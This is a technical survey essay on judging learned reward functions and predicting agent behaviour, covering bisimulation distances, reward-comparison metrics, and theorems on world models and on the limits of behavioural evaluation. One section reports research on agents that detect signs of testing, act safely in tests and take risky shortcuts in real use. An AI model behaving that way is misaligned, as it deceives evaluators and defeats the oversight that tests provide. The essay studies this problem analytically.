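where V*(s) is the best expected return from s. This holds because a return consists of an immediate reward and a discounted future. The immediate rewards differ by at most the first term. Moving a unit of probability from u to v changes the expected future return by at most d(u, v), so the futures differ by at most W.

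The limit can be loose. The corridor is worth 10 and the lobby 6, a difference of 4, but the distance between them is 10. The maximum over actions comes from "right", which earns 10 in the corridor and leads to room C from the lobby, even though an optimal robot would never go right in the lobby.

### One policy instead of every action

Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, calls this pessimism. In his example, two states have the same optimal value but different best actions, and the distance between them grows without limit as the rewards grow. He proposes fixing a policy π and comparing only what happens under it:

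d_π(s, t) = |r_π(s) − r_π(t)| + γ · W(P_π(s), P_π(t))

Here r_π(s) is the average reward in s when the agent follows π, and P_π(s) is the resulting distribution of next states. This distance is an upper bound on the difference in returns under π. For a policy that always picks the best door, the distance between the corridor and the lobby is 4, which equals the difference in their values.

Castro's distance is also easier to compute. The time needed to compute the original grows with roughly the fourth power of the number of states. If both the policy and the environment are deterministic, each state has only one possible next state, and W is the distance between the two next states. However, actions that π never takes don't affect Castro's distance.

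### Comparing a true reward with a learned one

The distances so far compare two states of the same decision process. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, compare a state s in one process with a state t in another:

d(s, t) = max over a of [ |R₁(s, a) − R₂(t, a)| + γ · W(P₁(s, a), P₂(t, a)) ]

This distance is provably symmetric, obeys a triangle inequality across three processes, and bounds the difference in optimal value between s and t. Its applications include transferring a policy from one environment to another. It also applies when the two processes share their states and dynamics and differ only in reward, with R₁ as the true reward and R₂ as the learned one. The distance between a state and its copy in the other process then measures how much the rewards disagree from that state onwards.

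For the building, where the true rewards for A, B and C are 10, 6 and 0, the distances are as follows.

| Learned reward for A, B, C | Corridor | Lobby | Hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 6 | 0 | 6 | 5.4 |
| 10, 1, 0 | 0 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 20, 12, 0 | 10 | 6 | 9 |

The top row is for the A, C, B reward. Its optimal values match the true ones in every state, because the best door in the lobby is worth 6 under both rewards. Comparing optimal values would therefore miss the error, while the distance detects it and locates it in the lobby. The hall's distance is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 because the maximum includes going right, even if the robot never does.

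Pessimism is useful here. If someone locks the corridor, so that going left leaves the robot in the hall, the hall's distance is still 5.4 because the comparison already included the turn the robot now has to make. A version with the policy fixed to "go to A" would have given the hall a distance of zero and missed the error, just as watching the robot's trips does.

A small distance is also good evidence that a policy will behave well. Tao and colleagues show that the regret of a policy transferred from one process to another is at most a weighted sum of its regret in the first process and the distance between the two. A policy that is optimal for the learned reward has no regret under that reward, so the distance alone limits how much true reward it can lose.

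But the bottom row of the table is a problem. Doubling every reward doesn't change what the robot does, yet it puts the hall at a distance of 9, which is larger than the hall's distance under the reward that sends the robot to C when the corridor is locked.

Another result from Tao and colleagues explains why. When two processes share their dynamics, the largest distance between any state and its copy is at most the largest reward gap divided by 1 − γ, and at least the gap itself, since the gap is one of the terms. The distance is therefore zero in every state only if the two rewards are equal for every action in every state. This is essentially the strictest grade of agreement, identical values, except that it averages over the possible next states.

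As a test of a learned reward, bisimulation belongs with structural identity, although it began as a theory of behaviour. That theory defines behaviour as whatever an outside observer can see, and the version for decision processes treats rewards as visible. Bisimulation therefore depends on the numbers in the reward function, but not on what a state is called or how a network represents it.

### A harmless change with a large distance

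Potential shaping shows how much stricter this test is than requiring the same policy ordering. Suppose the agent alternates between states x and y whatever it does. In each state it presses one of several buttons, which earn different rewards. The learned reward is the true one plus shaping, with a score of 0 for x and 1 for y, and γ is 0.9. Shaping adds 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 to the reward for moving from x to y, and 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 to the reward for moving from y to x.

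The ranking of policies doesn't change. The optimal value of x also stays the same, and that of y falls by 1. The reward gap is 0.9 in x and 1 in y whichever button the agent presses, so the distances between the states and their copies are

d(x) = 0.9 + 0.9 · d(y)

d(y) = 1 + 0.9 · d(x)

Substituting one equation into the other gives d(x) = 1.8 + 0.81 · d(x), so d(x) = 1.8 / 0.19, which is about 9.47, and d(y) is about 9.53. Since the largest gap is 1, no distance could exceed 10. The change is harmless and its STARC distance is zero, but its bisimulation distances are close to the maximum.

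The shaping terms cancel in the return, but the bisimulation distance takes the absolute value of each reward difference before adding, so from x the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.729 + 0.729 + …

Converting both rewards to STARC's canonical form first would bring the distance down to zero, but the distance would then no longer bound the difference between the original values, which is 1 in y. This matters to someone who uses the values themselves, for example to decide whether a trip is worth the electricity, but not to someone who only cares which policy is best.

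### New dynamics and new states

The distance depends on the dynamics, so changing the environment can make it much larger. In Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, the learned reward for the middle state is 50 and the true reward is −1, a gap of 51. With a discount of 0.9, the distance in the middle state is about 55 if the agent always has to move on. If the agent can stay, the distance satisfies d = 51 + 0.9 · d, so it is 510.

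The 55 would at least have been a warning before the change, when the STARC distance was still zero. But shaping that gave the middle state a score of −51 would produce a similar figure under the old dynamics and remain harmless even after the agent could stay, so nobody could tell from the 55 alone whether the reward's error was the harmless kind.

The distance in a single state can also fail to reflect errors in later states. Suppose an action leads from s to x or y with equal odds. The true reward is 2 in x and 0 in y, and the learned reward swaps these values. The distance is 2 in both x and y, but it is zero in s, because the optimal way of matching probability pairs x under one reward with y under the other. If y becomes 90 per cent likely, 0.8 of the probability can no longer be matched this way, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the distance in s rises to 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44. An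 evaluator should therefore check the distance in every state, not just the starting state.

Measuring how far a new state is from known ones requires knowing its rewards and successors. Suppose someone builds a second lobby with the same doors to B and C. Under the true reward, it is at distance zero from the old lobby, so the robot can treat the two alike. The distance is also zero under the A, C, B reward, so the robot correctly recognises the new lobby as equivalent to the old one but still wrongly chooses the door to C. Errors in a learned reward also affect any distance computed from it. If the reward model responds to door colour and the new doors are a different colour, the robot may not recognise that the lobbies are equivalent.

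A bisimulation distance learned from a fixed set of recorded steps can be wrong even when the rewards are right, because the data may lack steps from the successor states. Zang, Li and colleagues (2023) examine this problem in *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose the data contain two states with zero reward but no steps from their successors. With a discount factor of 0.9, a network could put the two states 10 apart and their successors 10 / 0.9 ≈ 11.1 apart. The equation would then hold on the data and the training error would be zero, even if the true distance were also zero. The same is true of any positive number in place of 10. Zang and colleagues reduce the problem by relying on pairs of states whose next actions are in the data. This improved results on two benchmarks, but it doesn't supply the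 missing information about the successors.

Rare rewards cause a different failure. Until an agent finds a reward, every difference in observed reward is zero, so all states are at distance zero from one another. In *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) replace the observed rewards with samples from a learned reward predictor. They prove that this keeps the states apart on average, provided the predictor's errors have some minimum variance. The method helped agents explore in simulated robot tasks and mazes. But where all true rewards are zero, the separation comes from the predictor's noise and mistakes, so it is poor evidence that the states differ in anything the user cares about.

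### Training a representation on the distance

In practice, researchers have mainly used bisimulation to shape what a network represents. A driving system's camera picks up clouds, buildings and shadows, most of which don't matter for driving. If the distance between the network's internal codes for two images equaled the bisimulation distance between the situations they show, images that differed only in their clouds would get the same code.

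In *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) train an encoder to make the distance between the codes for two images match the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between the predicted next codes. In tests on simulated robots with plain backgrounds, a rival method that learned to reconstruct the images generally did best. With natural videos playing in the background, the bisimulation method did substantially better than its rivals. An encoder trained with simple moving circles in the background also worked with natural video it had never seen.

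In a driving simulator, the method covered 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for SAC, a standard algorithm that learned directly from the images, and 107 for DeepMDP, which trains its encoder to predict rewards and the next encoded state. However, the method's crashes were more severe than DeepMDP's, and each method was trained only three times.

A much larger study makes the benefit look doubtful. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, tested five methods based on such distances, along with SAC and DeepMDP, in 370 combinations of task and distraction. Zhang and colleagues' method consistently did worst. SAC and DeepMDP were competitive, and the greyscale videos that earlier work relied on were hardly more difficult than a plain background.

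Luo and colleagues also measured directly how well each encoder filtered out distractions, by checking whether images of the same situation with different noise got similar codes. An encoder trained only on a bisimulation-style distance did some filtering, but less than one trained only to predict its own next code. Adding the distance to that prediction task generally did not help. When the background was a still image not seen in training, every method did poorly.

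Part of the explanation is theoretical. The original distance, with its maximum over actions, ignores irrelevant noise completely, but it is hard to compute, so all five methods approximate fixed-policy versions or relatives of them. These aren't guaranteed to ignore the noise, even if the policy is optimal. Suppose a driver has two equally good routes, one of which gives its reward sooner, and picks between them by the shape of the clouds. The clouds then affect the rewards under that policy, so the distance treats them as relevant. Researchers still use the approach despite these results. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) trains a model for planning from images with a fixed-policy objective of this kind.

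Even a perfect encoder of this type depends on the reward used to train it. Zhang and colleagues prove that the representation keeps everything that causally affects the reward, so it carries over to new rewards that depend on the same factors or fewer. They reused an encoder trained on walking to teach a simulated robot to stand and run. They say this encoder wouldn't carry over to picking up objects, because the walking reward doesn't depend on objects and the encoder will ignore them.

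If a household robot's learned reward wrongly ignores vases, an encoder trained on that reward may leave vases out of the robot's representation. Correcting the reward later wouldn't be enough, because a policy that used the old representation couldn't tell where the vases were.

In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) learn a representation without using a reward. Their agents learn to bring about as many distinguishable outcomes as possible, and the representation keeps what helps to identify which behaviour led to which outcome. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it preserves every feature relevant to control and drops the rest. It would keep a vase that a robot can knock over, for example. It would miss anything that matters to the user but that the agent can't influence and that doesn't affect what the agent can do.

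### Averages that hide differences

Castro's distance compares average rewards. In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that this hides real differences. In their example, a policy earns 0 or 1 with equal chance in each of two states, but takes different actions in the two states. The average rewards are equal, so the distance is zero and a network trained on it would treat the states as the same. They propose drawing an action in each state independently and averaging the absolute gap between the two rewards, which gives 0.5 in this example. They added this change and an adjustable weight between rewards and next states to two existing methods, and report better performance on simulated robot tasks.

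A comparison between a true and a learned reward would have the same weakness. Suppose the robot tosses a coin in the lobby. It earns 3 on average under both the true reward and the A, C, B reward, so a fixed-policy distance between them is zero.

The proposed remedy doesn't help here. Drawing the doors independently gives an average gap of 3 between the true reward and the A, C, B reward. But the average gap between the true reward and a perfect copy of it is also 3, because the two draws pick different doors half the time. The measure therefore mixes disagreement about rewards with randomness in the policy. Comparing the rewards for the *same* door, as Tao and colleagues' distance does, gives 6 for the A, C, B reward and 0 for the perfect copy.

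### Consistency in language-model agents

A nonzero distance from a state to itself can be useful for measuring randomness. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, use such a distance for language-model agents that talk to users and call software tools. Such an agent can act differently each time it starts from the same point in a conversation.

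Their state is the conversation so far. They replace the reward gap with a measure of disagreement between two actions, which a language model scores as 0 if each implies the other, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. The distance from a state to itself is the expected discounted disagreement between two independent runs from that state. If this distance is 0.1, at least 80 per cent of the agent's choices at that point have the same meaning, assuming the model's judgements are reliable.

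Abichandani and colleagues trained small Qwen models to reduce this number. They measured inconsistency as how much progress on a task varied between runs, relative to average progress. On ToolSandbox, a test of tool use, inconsistency fell by about half for a model with 3 billion parameters. It fell in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, and average final progress rose in all eight.

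The exception was a 7-billion-parameter model on τ²-bench, a test that includes airline customer service. On one task, its average progress fell from 0.375 to 0.125 and varied less between runs, so the model was failing more consistently. On ToolSandbox, a model of the same size became more consistent but completed 25.0 per cent of tasks on its first attempt instead of 29.7 per cent.

With the reward removed from the equation, an agent that fails in the same way every time gets a perfect score. Abichandani and colleagues acknowledge that consistency doesn't imply correctness. They think their training avoided this extreme case because it started from agents that were already fairly competent. They also note that the measure may need retraining for new domains.

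## Proofs about predicting an agent in situations not yet tested

If an agent has no separate reward model, an evaluator has no learned reward to compare with the true one and must often rely on behaviour alone. Recent theorems show that an agent that behaves well in a great many situations must have an accurate model of the world, meaning what it has learned about where actions lead, but they don't show that it must have learned the correct goal.

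### Competence requires a model of the world

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that follow instructions. Each instruction is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the lobby and then room B, or a choice between several sequences. The researchers prove that if an agent does well on enough of these instructions, an observer can work out the environment's transition dynamics from the agent's choices alone.

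The idea is easiest to see in a simpler version from *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026). Suppose the robot's wheels slip, so that turning left in the hall takes it into the corridor with probability 0.7, and that it can always get back to the hall. Someone asks it either to get into the corridor three times in a row or to miss it on the first attempt, and its first move commits it to one of the two. Three successes in a row have a probability of 0.7³ = 0.343 and a miss has a probability of 0.3, so a capable robot commits to the three successes. If it must instead succeed four times in a row, the probability falls to 0.24 and the robot commits to the miss. From these two choices, an observer who knows nothing about the wheels can conclude that the probability p of entering the corridor satisfies p³ ≥ 1 − p and p⁴ ≤ 1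 − p, which puts p between 0.68 and 0.72, and longer runs narrow the range.

The original theorem uses goals that count successes, and it allows for imperfect agents. Let n be the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence, and let δ be the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

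For p = 0.7 and 101 sub-goals, this is 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one that succeeds half as often as it could. But Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the next step, its choices don't narrow down what the transition probabilities could be, even if it acts optimally.

The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed dynamics, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent meets the standard on every goal in the required set, which an evaluator could rarely check. The method still seems to work when this second assumption fails, at least on a small scale. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply. The average error of the recovered model still shrank at about the predicted rate as the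 agents learned to handle longer goals.

Cifuentes extends the result to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything, provided δ is below one half. Oddly, the dynamics can always be recovered from the agent's choices, even if every state looks the same to it. The agent has unlimited time, so it can wander at random until it has made all the attempts it needs. Its only real decision is the opening move, and making that move well requires knowing p. Cifuentes notes that the result would fail if the goals concerned what the agent observes instead of the true states, and might fail if the agent were penalised for slowness. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, recover a model of the observations instead, for agents whose environment can return to an earlier point.

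The theorem shows that the agent "contains a world model" only in the sense that the information is in its policy. It doesn't show that the agent plans with this information or stores it in any recognisable form. The robot that looks up its turns in a huge table would also contain a world model in this sense, if the table covered enough goals.

An agent with only one goal needs to know much less. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, treat all possible dynamics as equally likely and calculate how much information an optimal policy for one known reward gives about the environment. With n states and m actions, it gives exactly n·log₂ m bits. For an environment the size of the building, with six states and two actions, this is six bits, or six yes-or-no answers, because there are 2⁶ = 64 possible policies and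 each is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. A full description of the dynamics takes 60 probabilities. The number of bits is the same for every reward that isn't constant across states.

### Adapting to changed causes

An earlier theorem keeps the goal fixed and varies the environment. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent with a known utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Someone then intervenes on the agent's environment, for example by setting one variable to a constant or hiding one of the agent's observations. The agent knows about the change and adjusts its policy. If it does well after every such change, one can derive from its policies an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility, including which variables influence which. When the agent's regret is small, the model's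 error grows in proportion to it, and when regret is zero the model is exact, except in rare cases where effects cancel out.

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, explains the proof using the points at which an agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose a standard drug cures half of all patients, and a newer one works only in patients with a certain gene. An experimenter gradually raises the share of patients with the gene. If an agent that wants to cure as many patients as possible switches to the newer drug when the share reaches 62.5 per cent, it is acting as if that drug cures 0.5 / 0.625 = 80 per cent of patients with the gene. The proof repeats this inference for every relevant variable.

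The proof covers only decisions, such as diagnosing a patient, that don't alter the variables the utility depends on. It doesn't cover a robot whose turns change its location, although Richens and Everitt expect the result could be extended.

Adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose a barometer falls whenever a storm arrives. An agent that knows how often the two occur together can plan for many different goals without knowing which causes the other. But if someone pushes the needle down by hand, an agent that thinks barometers cause storms will take shelter for no reason. What an agent must know to behave well therefore depends on which situations it must handle.

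### The goal is still an input

Both theorems start from a known goal. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a model. Richens and colleagues address the remaining case, inferring a model from a policy and a goal.

An accurate model is compatible with any goal. Richens and Everitt prove that a causal model of the environment is enough to find a good policy for any utility function over the model's variables. A robot with the A, C, B reward could therefore have the same perfect floor plan as one with the user's true reward. When someone locks the corridor, the floor plan only helps the robot with the A, C, B reward get to room C.

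Levine says that recovering an agent's model and goal together from its behaviour is impossible in principle without further assumptions, because the same behaviour fits many pairs of model and goal. Richens and colleagues describe a variant of their theorem that shows the difficulty. It assumes only that the agent acts well *according to its own model*, not that it succeeds, and the same procedure then recovers that model. If a robot goes to C when told to go to B, and to B when told to go to C, the procedure would give a floor plan with the two labels swapped. But the robot would behave the same way if it had a correct floor plan and were pursuing the wrong room.

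### Bounds on behaviour in a new environment

Usually an evaluator has seen the agent in one environment and wants to know what it will do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much anyone can predict in this position. They make three main assumptions:

- The agent behaves as if it has a causal model and picks whatever decision has the highest expected utility according to that model.
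- The model is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment.
- The evaluator can observe the utility, scaled from 0 to 1, and has data on every decision. An agent that always did the same thing would not provide such data.

These assumptions still leave many possible models. For two decisions d and e, the preference gap is the expected utility of d minus that of e, according to the agent's model. If the gap is positive in every model that fits the data, the evaluator can be sure that the agent won't choose e.

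Suppose the new environment fixes some variable Z at the value z. If each outcome is simply good or bad, and the agent sees nothing else before deciding, the smallest possible gap is

P_d(z, good) − P_e(z, good) − [1 − P_e(z)]

P_d(z, good) is the share of training cases under decision d in which Z already had the value z and the outcome was good. The term in brackets is the share of cases in which Z had some other value. Nobody has seen what would happen in those cases if Z had the value z, so the bound allows for the worst possibility, that d would always fail in them and e would always succeed.

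Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It is about to see patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In the training data, 40% of patients already had that blood pressure.

| | Recoveries among the 40 | Recoveries among the other 60, if the drug fixed their blood pressure | Possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
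| Treatment 1 | 40 | Unknown | 40 to 100 |
| Treatment 2 | 20 | Unknown | 20 to 80 |

The gap in favour of treatment 1 could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8, so the evaluator can't rule out the AI choosing either treatment. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit the training data perfectly. In one, treatment 1 would cure 80 patients in 100 and treatment 2 would cure 20, so an AI with this model would choose treatment 1. In the other, treatment 1 would cure 40 and treatment 2 would cure 80, so an AI with this model would choose treatment 2.

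More familiar situations are easier to predict. With the same recovery rates, the evaluator could rule out treatment 2 if more than two thirds of the training patients already had the relevant blood pressure. Data from several environments also tighten the bounds. But the bounds get looser if the AI's predictions are only roughly right. Allowing an error of 0.1 in its probabilities lowers the smallest possible gap from −0.4 to −0.55.

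In some cases the bounds are uninformative. If the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but neither it nor the evaluator has any information about how, the gap can be as low as −1 whatever the training data were. Behaviour also cannot answer some questions about what the AI intends. For instance, Bellot and colleagues prove that it cannot show whether the AI believes its decisions would be equally good for a patient from another group, on one standard definition of fairness.

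The bounds are also uninformative if the AI has learned to pursue something other than the utility the evaluator observes and nobody knows how the two are related. Suppose the AI pursues its own idea of health, while the evaluator measures a biomarker. If the AI counts at least 90 per cent of patients with a good biomarker as healthy, the smallest possible gap in favour of treatment 1 is −0.64. Without that assumption, it is −1. This seriously limits the bounds' use for checking a learned objective, because they are informative only if the evaluator already knows roughly what the objective is.

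### Agents that can tell when someone is testing them

The results so far assume that an agent acts the same way whether or not it is being tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) drops this assumption. In one example, an agent has to get past lava. Blue guardrails line the bridge in every test, but only half the time in real use. An agent that takes the safe path when it sees guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't will pass every test.

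Santos-Grueiro's theorem assumes that the evaluator sees the agent in only a finite set of interactions, that some possible objectives lead the agent to respond to signs of testing, and that two possible objectives produce the same behaviour in the tested interactions but different behaviour elsewhere. No test of this kind can distinguish those two objectives, so passing it shows only that the agent's objective belongs to a class that would pass. The proof uses the fact that the probability of any test record is a product of the evaluator's probabilities and the agent's. If two agents act alike throughout the test, every factor is the same, so each record is equally probable for both. Santos-Grueiro also demonstrates with a small language model that compliance can depend on signs of testing.

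The theorem itself adds very little to the known fact that different rewards can explain the same demonstrations. Its third assumption almost states the conclusion, and the proof would still work if no agent ever noticed a test. The true reward and the A, C, B reward already satisfy the third assumption when every test starts in the hall with the corridor open. Santos-Grueiro accepts that such pairs of objectives follow from finite testing, but he also names the agent's response to the test as the key feature behind the result, which seems wrong for the theorem he proves.

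The ambiguity is harder to remove if the robot can recognise tests. An evaluator can normally expose the A, C, B reward by locking the corridor or starting the robot in the lobby, but a robot that recognises tests can behave well in those too, because each new test comes with the same signs. If the signs count as part of the situation, this is ordinary ambiguity again, but the untested situations are the ones without those signs, which the evaluator can't reach by adding more tests of the same kind.

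A second result in the same work is more useful because it suggests a remedy. Let V be the largest difference between testing and real use in the probability of any kind of action, and let I be the mutual information between what the agent observes and whether it is in a test, measured in natural units. Then

V ≤ √(2I)

If the agent's observations let it guess correctly whether it is being tested 55 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50, I is about 0.005 and V is at most 0.1. A dangerous action could then be up to 10 percentage points more likely in real use than in testing. Reducing this limit to 0.1 points would require the agent to guess correctly no more than about 50.05 per cent of the time. The observations include everything the agent sees, so the tests would have to resemble real use in almost every respect. If the agent can always tell the difference, the bound is above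 1 and doesn't limit how much its behaviour could change.

### Recovering goals and concepts

Levine lists an open problem about recovering an agent's causal model from its behaviour when its utility is known, which is narrower than recovering the goal and the model together. Richens and Everitt's proof assumes that an observer can query the agent's exact policy as often as they like, but in practice each query would return a single action. Levine asks how many experiments would be enough to recover the model to a given accuracy under that limit, and how the number depends on the agent's regret. He suggests starting with two variables, where one can compute every model that fits the agent's behaviour.

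Levine would like a theory that predicts an agent's goal from how it was trained. Such a theory could supply the extra assumption that behaviour alone can't. But the theory can't simply be that agents pursue their training reward, because, as Levine notes, they often don't.

Even a perfectly recovered model might use concepts that mean nothing to the user. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when this can be ruled out. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Alice's latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

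- **Mediation.** Once you know the latent, neither observation tells you anything more about the other.
- **Redundancy.** You can work out the latent from either observation alone.

For example, two well-separated regions of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, so you can determine it from either one. Once you know the temperature, knowing about the molecules in one region doesn't help you predict those in the other.

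Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latents satisfy mediation. They prove that Alice is then guaranteed to be able to compute her latent from Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use either observation alone as his latent, and Alice would have to be able to compute hers from it. If both agents' latents are natural, each determines the other. If the conditions hold only approximately, the results still hold approximately.

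Many concepts don't qualify. For a coin of unknown bias, two batches of 1,000 flips are independent once you know the bias, but neither batch reveals the bias exactly. Whether the coin mostly lands heads comes close to redundancy, because you will usually get the same answer from either batch.

A user's preferences could qualify in the right circumstances. Suppose the user talks about the rooms on Monday and again on Tuesday, either conversation alone is enough to work out the ranking A, B, C, and the conversations have nothing else in common. Then any robot that predicts both conversations correctly, with latents that account for the connection between them, must have latents from which the ranking can be computed. This is a structural match between the robot and the user, but it only concerns what the robot can represent about the user. The robot could represent the user's ranking perfectly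 and still choose its own turns by the A, C, B reward.

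## Simulations in which the true reward is known

The regret bounds for EPIC and STARC are too loose to predict how an agent will do with a particular learned reward, and DARD has no proven bound. Researchers have therefore tested the distances in simulations, where they can write the true reward themselves. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Choose an environment and a true reward.
2. Learn other rewards from data that the true reward generates, or write them by hand.
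3. Measure how far each one is from the true reward.
4. Train a policy on each one and measure how much true reward the policy earns.

If a distance is useful, rewards that it measures as close in step 3 should produce good policies in step 4. The experiments that introduced the three distances date from 2020 to 2023 and use simple simulated robots and small random decision processes, all very small by current standards.

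### A maze with a movable wall

Gleave and colleagues first checked that EPIC assigns equivalent rewards a distance close to zero. In their simplest task, an agent moves along a line towards a target, and they compared a reward of 1 near the target with a shaped version of the same reward. EPIC gave a distance of less than 0.001. The obvious alternative, correlating the total returns of whole trips under the two rewards, gave 0.56, because shaping changes a trip's return by an amount that depends on where the trip starts, and the starting point varied. A rough version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training policies on the same rewards would have taken about four hours.

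Their main test was PointMaze, in which an agent has to get round a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards in four ways. Regression fits a network to the true reward's values, and preference learning fits one to simulated choices between short clips. The other two methods are versions of Fu and colleagues' adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward and a policy together from expert demonstrations. One version bases the reward on the state alone, and the other also uses the action.

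Gleave and colleagues then trained nine new policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. A policy trained in the original maze would run into the wall in the second. They measured the distances on steps taken by a random policy, by an expert and by a mixture of the two. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward | EPIC distance: random | Expert | Mixture | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
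|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, state and action | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage (written by hand) | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Policies trained on the two rewards closest to the true reward performed well in both mazes. This is the best evidence here for comparing reward values, because a small distance measured in the first maze predicted success in the second.

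After the wall moved, training on the preference reward produced better policies than training on the true reward. No policy can earn a higher true return than an optimal one, so training on the true reward must have stopped short of the optimum. The returns in step 4 therefore depend on the training algorithm as well as the reward, which is the fault Gleave and colleagues found with the rollout method.

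The adversarial rewards failed differently. The policies trained alongside them scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, about as well as policies trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on the same finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues suggest that these rewards were reasonable on the steps the original policies took, but not on the different steps a policy takes when it learns from scratch. The wall and starting point had not changed, so the new policies reached unfamiliar states through their own exploration. A developer who watched only the original policies would have approved both rewards.

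I would not use the table to rank learning methods, because regression and preference learning got fresh labels from the true reward, while the adversarial methods got only demonstrations. The four learned rewards are also an easy test of a distance, since two are very close to the true reward and two are very far from it. Somewhat stronger evidence comes from rewards saved partway through training, where the distance and the regret rose and fell together.

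### An error that two data sets missed

Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage, the last reward in the table, to make their own method fail. It equals the true reward except near one spot, far from the agent and on the other side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. A random policy rarely reaches that spot, and an expert can get to the goal without going there.

On random data Mirage looked better than any of the learned rewards. On expert data its estimated distance was 0.00005, the same as for the true reward compared with itself. Only data from the mixed policy revealed its flaw, because that policy had a 5 per cent chance at each step of switching between acting expertly and acting at random, so it often got round the wall and then wandered off. The estimate on random data was also very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.003 to 0.035, presumably because it depended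 on whether a few samples landed near the mirage.

A policy trained on Mirage had a return of −30.4, which exposed the problem at once. This behavioural test caught an error that comparing reward values had missed on two reasonable-looking data sets. This is because training searches for the highest reward, so it tends to find states that the reward overvalues, whereas a fixed data set contains them only by chance. But training can't expose an overvalued state whose reward is still lower than the best state's, as in the A, C, B reward.

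Gleave and colleagues also tried four deliberately bad coverage distributions. One confined the agent to a small square that excluded the goal. On that data, the regression reward, which trains good policies, had a distance of 0.71 from the true reward, while one of the adversarial rewards had a distance of only 0.56. Mirage's distance was 0.04 or less on all four distributions. Poor coverage can therefore make a good reward look bad or a bad reward look good.

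They sensibly recommend broad coverage of plausible steps. However, they knew where the mirage was when they judged that the mixture had worked, and a developer looking for an unknown error can't check the result that way.

### Rewards for steps that cannot happen

Wulfe and colleagues made the first serious challenge to EPIC's results when they tested it alongside DARD in two other environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent must reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and in Reacher, a robot arm must touch a target. These are the results for two learned rewards, with distances measured on random data. Higher returns are better.

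| Environment and reward | DARD distance | EPIC distance | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls, regression | 0.03 | 0.69 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls, preferences | 0.11 | 0.70 | 10.8 |
| Reacher, regression | 0.05 | 0.18 | 82.3 |
| Reacher, preferences | 0.06 | 0.17 | 32.8 |

Policies trained on the true reward scored 9.6 in Bouncing Balls and 82.4 in Reacher. EPIC therefore placed two rewards very far from the true one, even though they trained better policies. In Reacher, it placed the worse reward slightly closer to the true reward, but the difference is only about one and a half standard errors, so EPIC did not clearly distinguish the two.

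Wulfe and colleagues blamed the impossible steps that EPIC includes, and they tested this explanation. They wrote a reward that was correct on every possible step and pure noise on the impossible ones. In Bouncing Balls, its EPIC distance was 0.64 and its DARD distance was zero, and policies trained on it were as good as those from any other reward. They also trained a regression model on the impossible combinations of steps that EPIC uses. Its EPIC distance was 0.01, compared with 0.69 for the ordinary regression model, but the two models produced about equally good policies.

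This is convincing about the cause, but it doesn't show that EPIC's large distances would be misleading under new dynamics, because Wulfe and colleagues trained and tested every policy under the same dynamics.

DARD ordered the learned rewards correctly, but its values are hard to interpret on their own. In Reacher, a reward at a distance of 0.05 had a return of 82, while one at 0.06 had a return of 33. In Bouncing Balls, a reward at 0.11 was good. A developer with a single reward model at a distance of 0.06 could not tell from that value whether the model was good.

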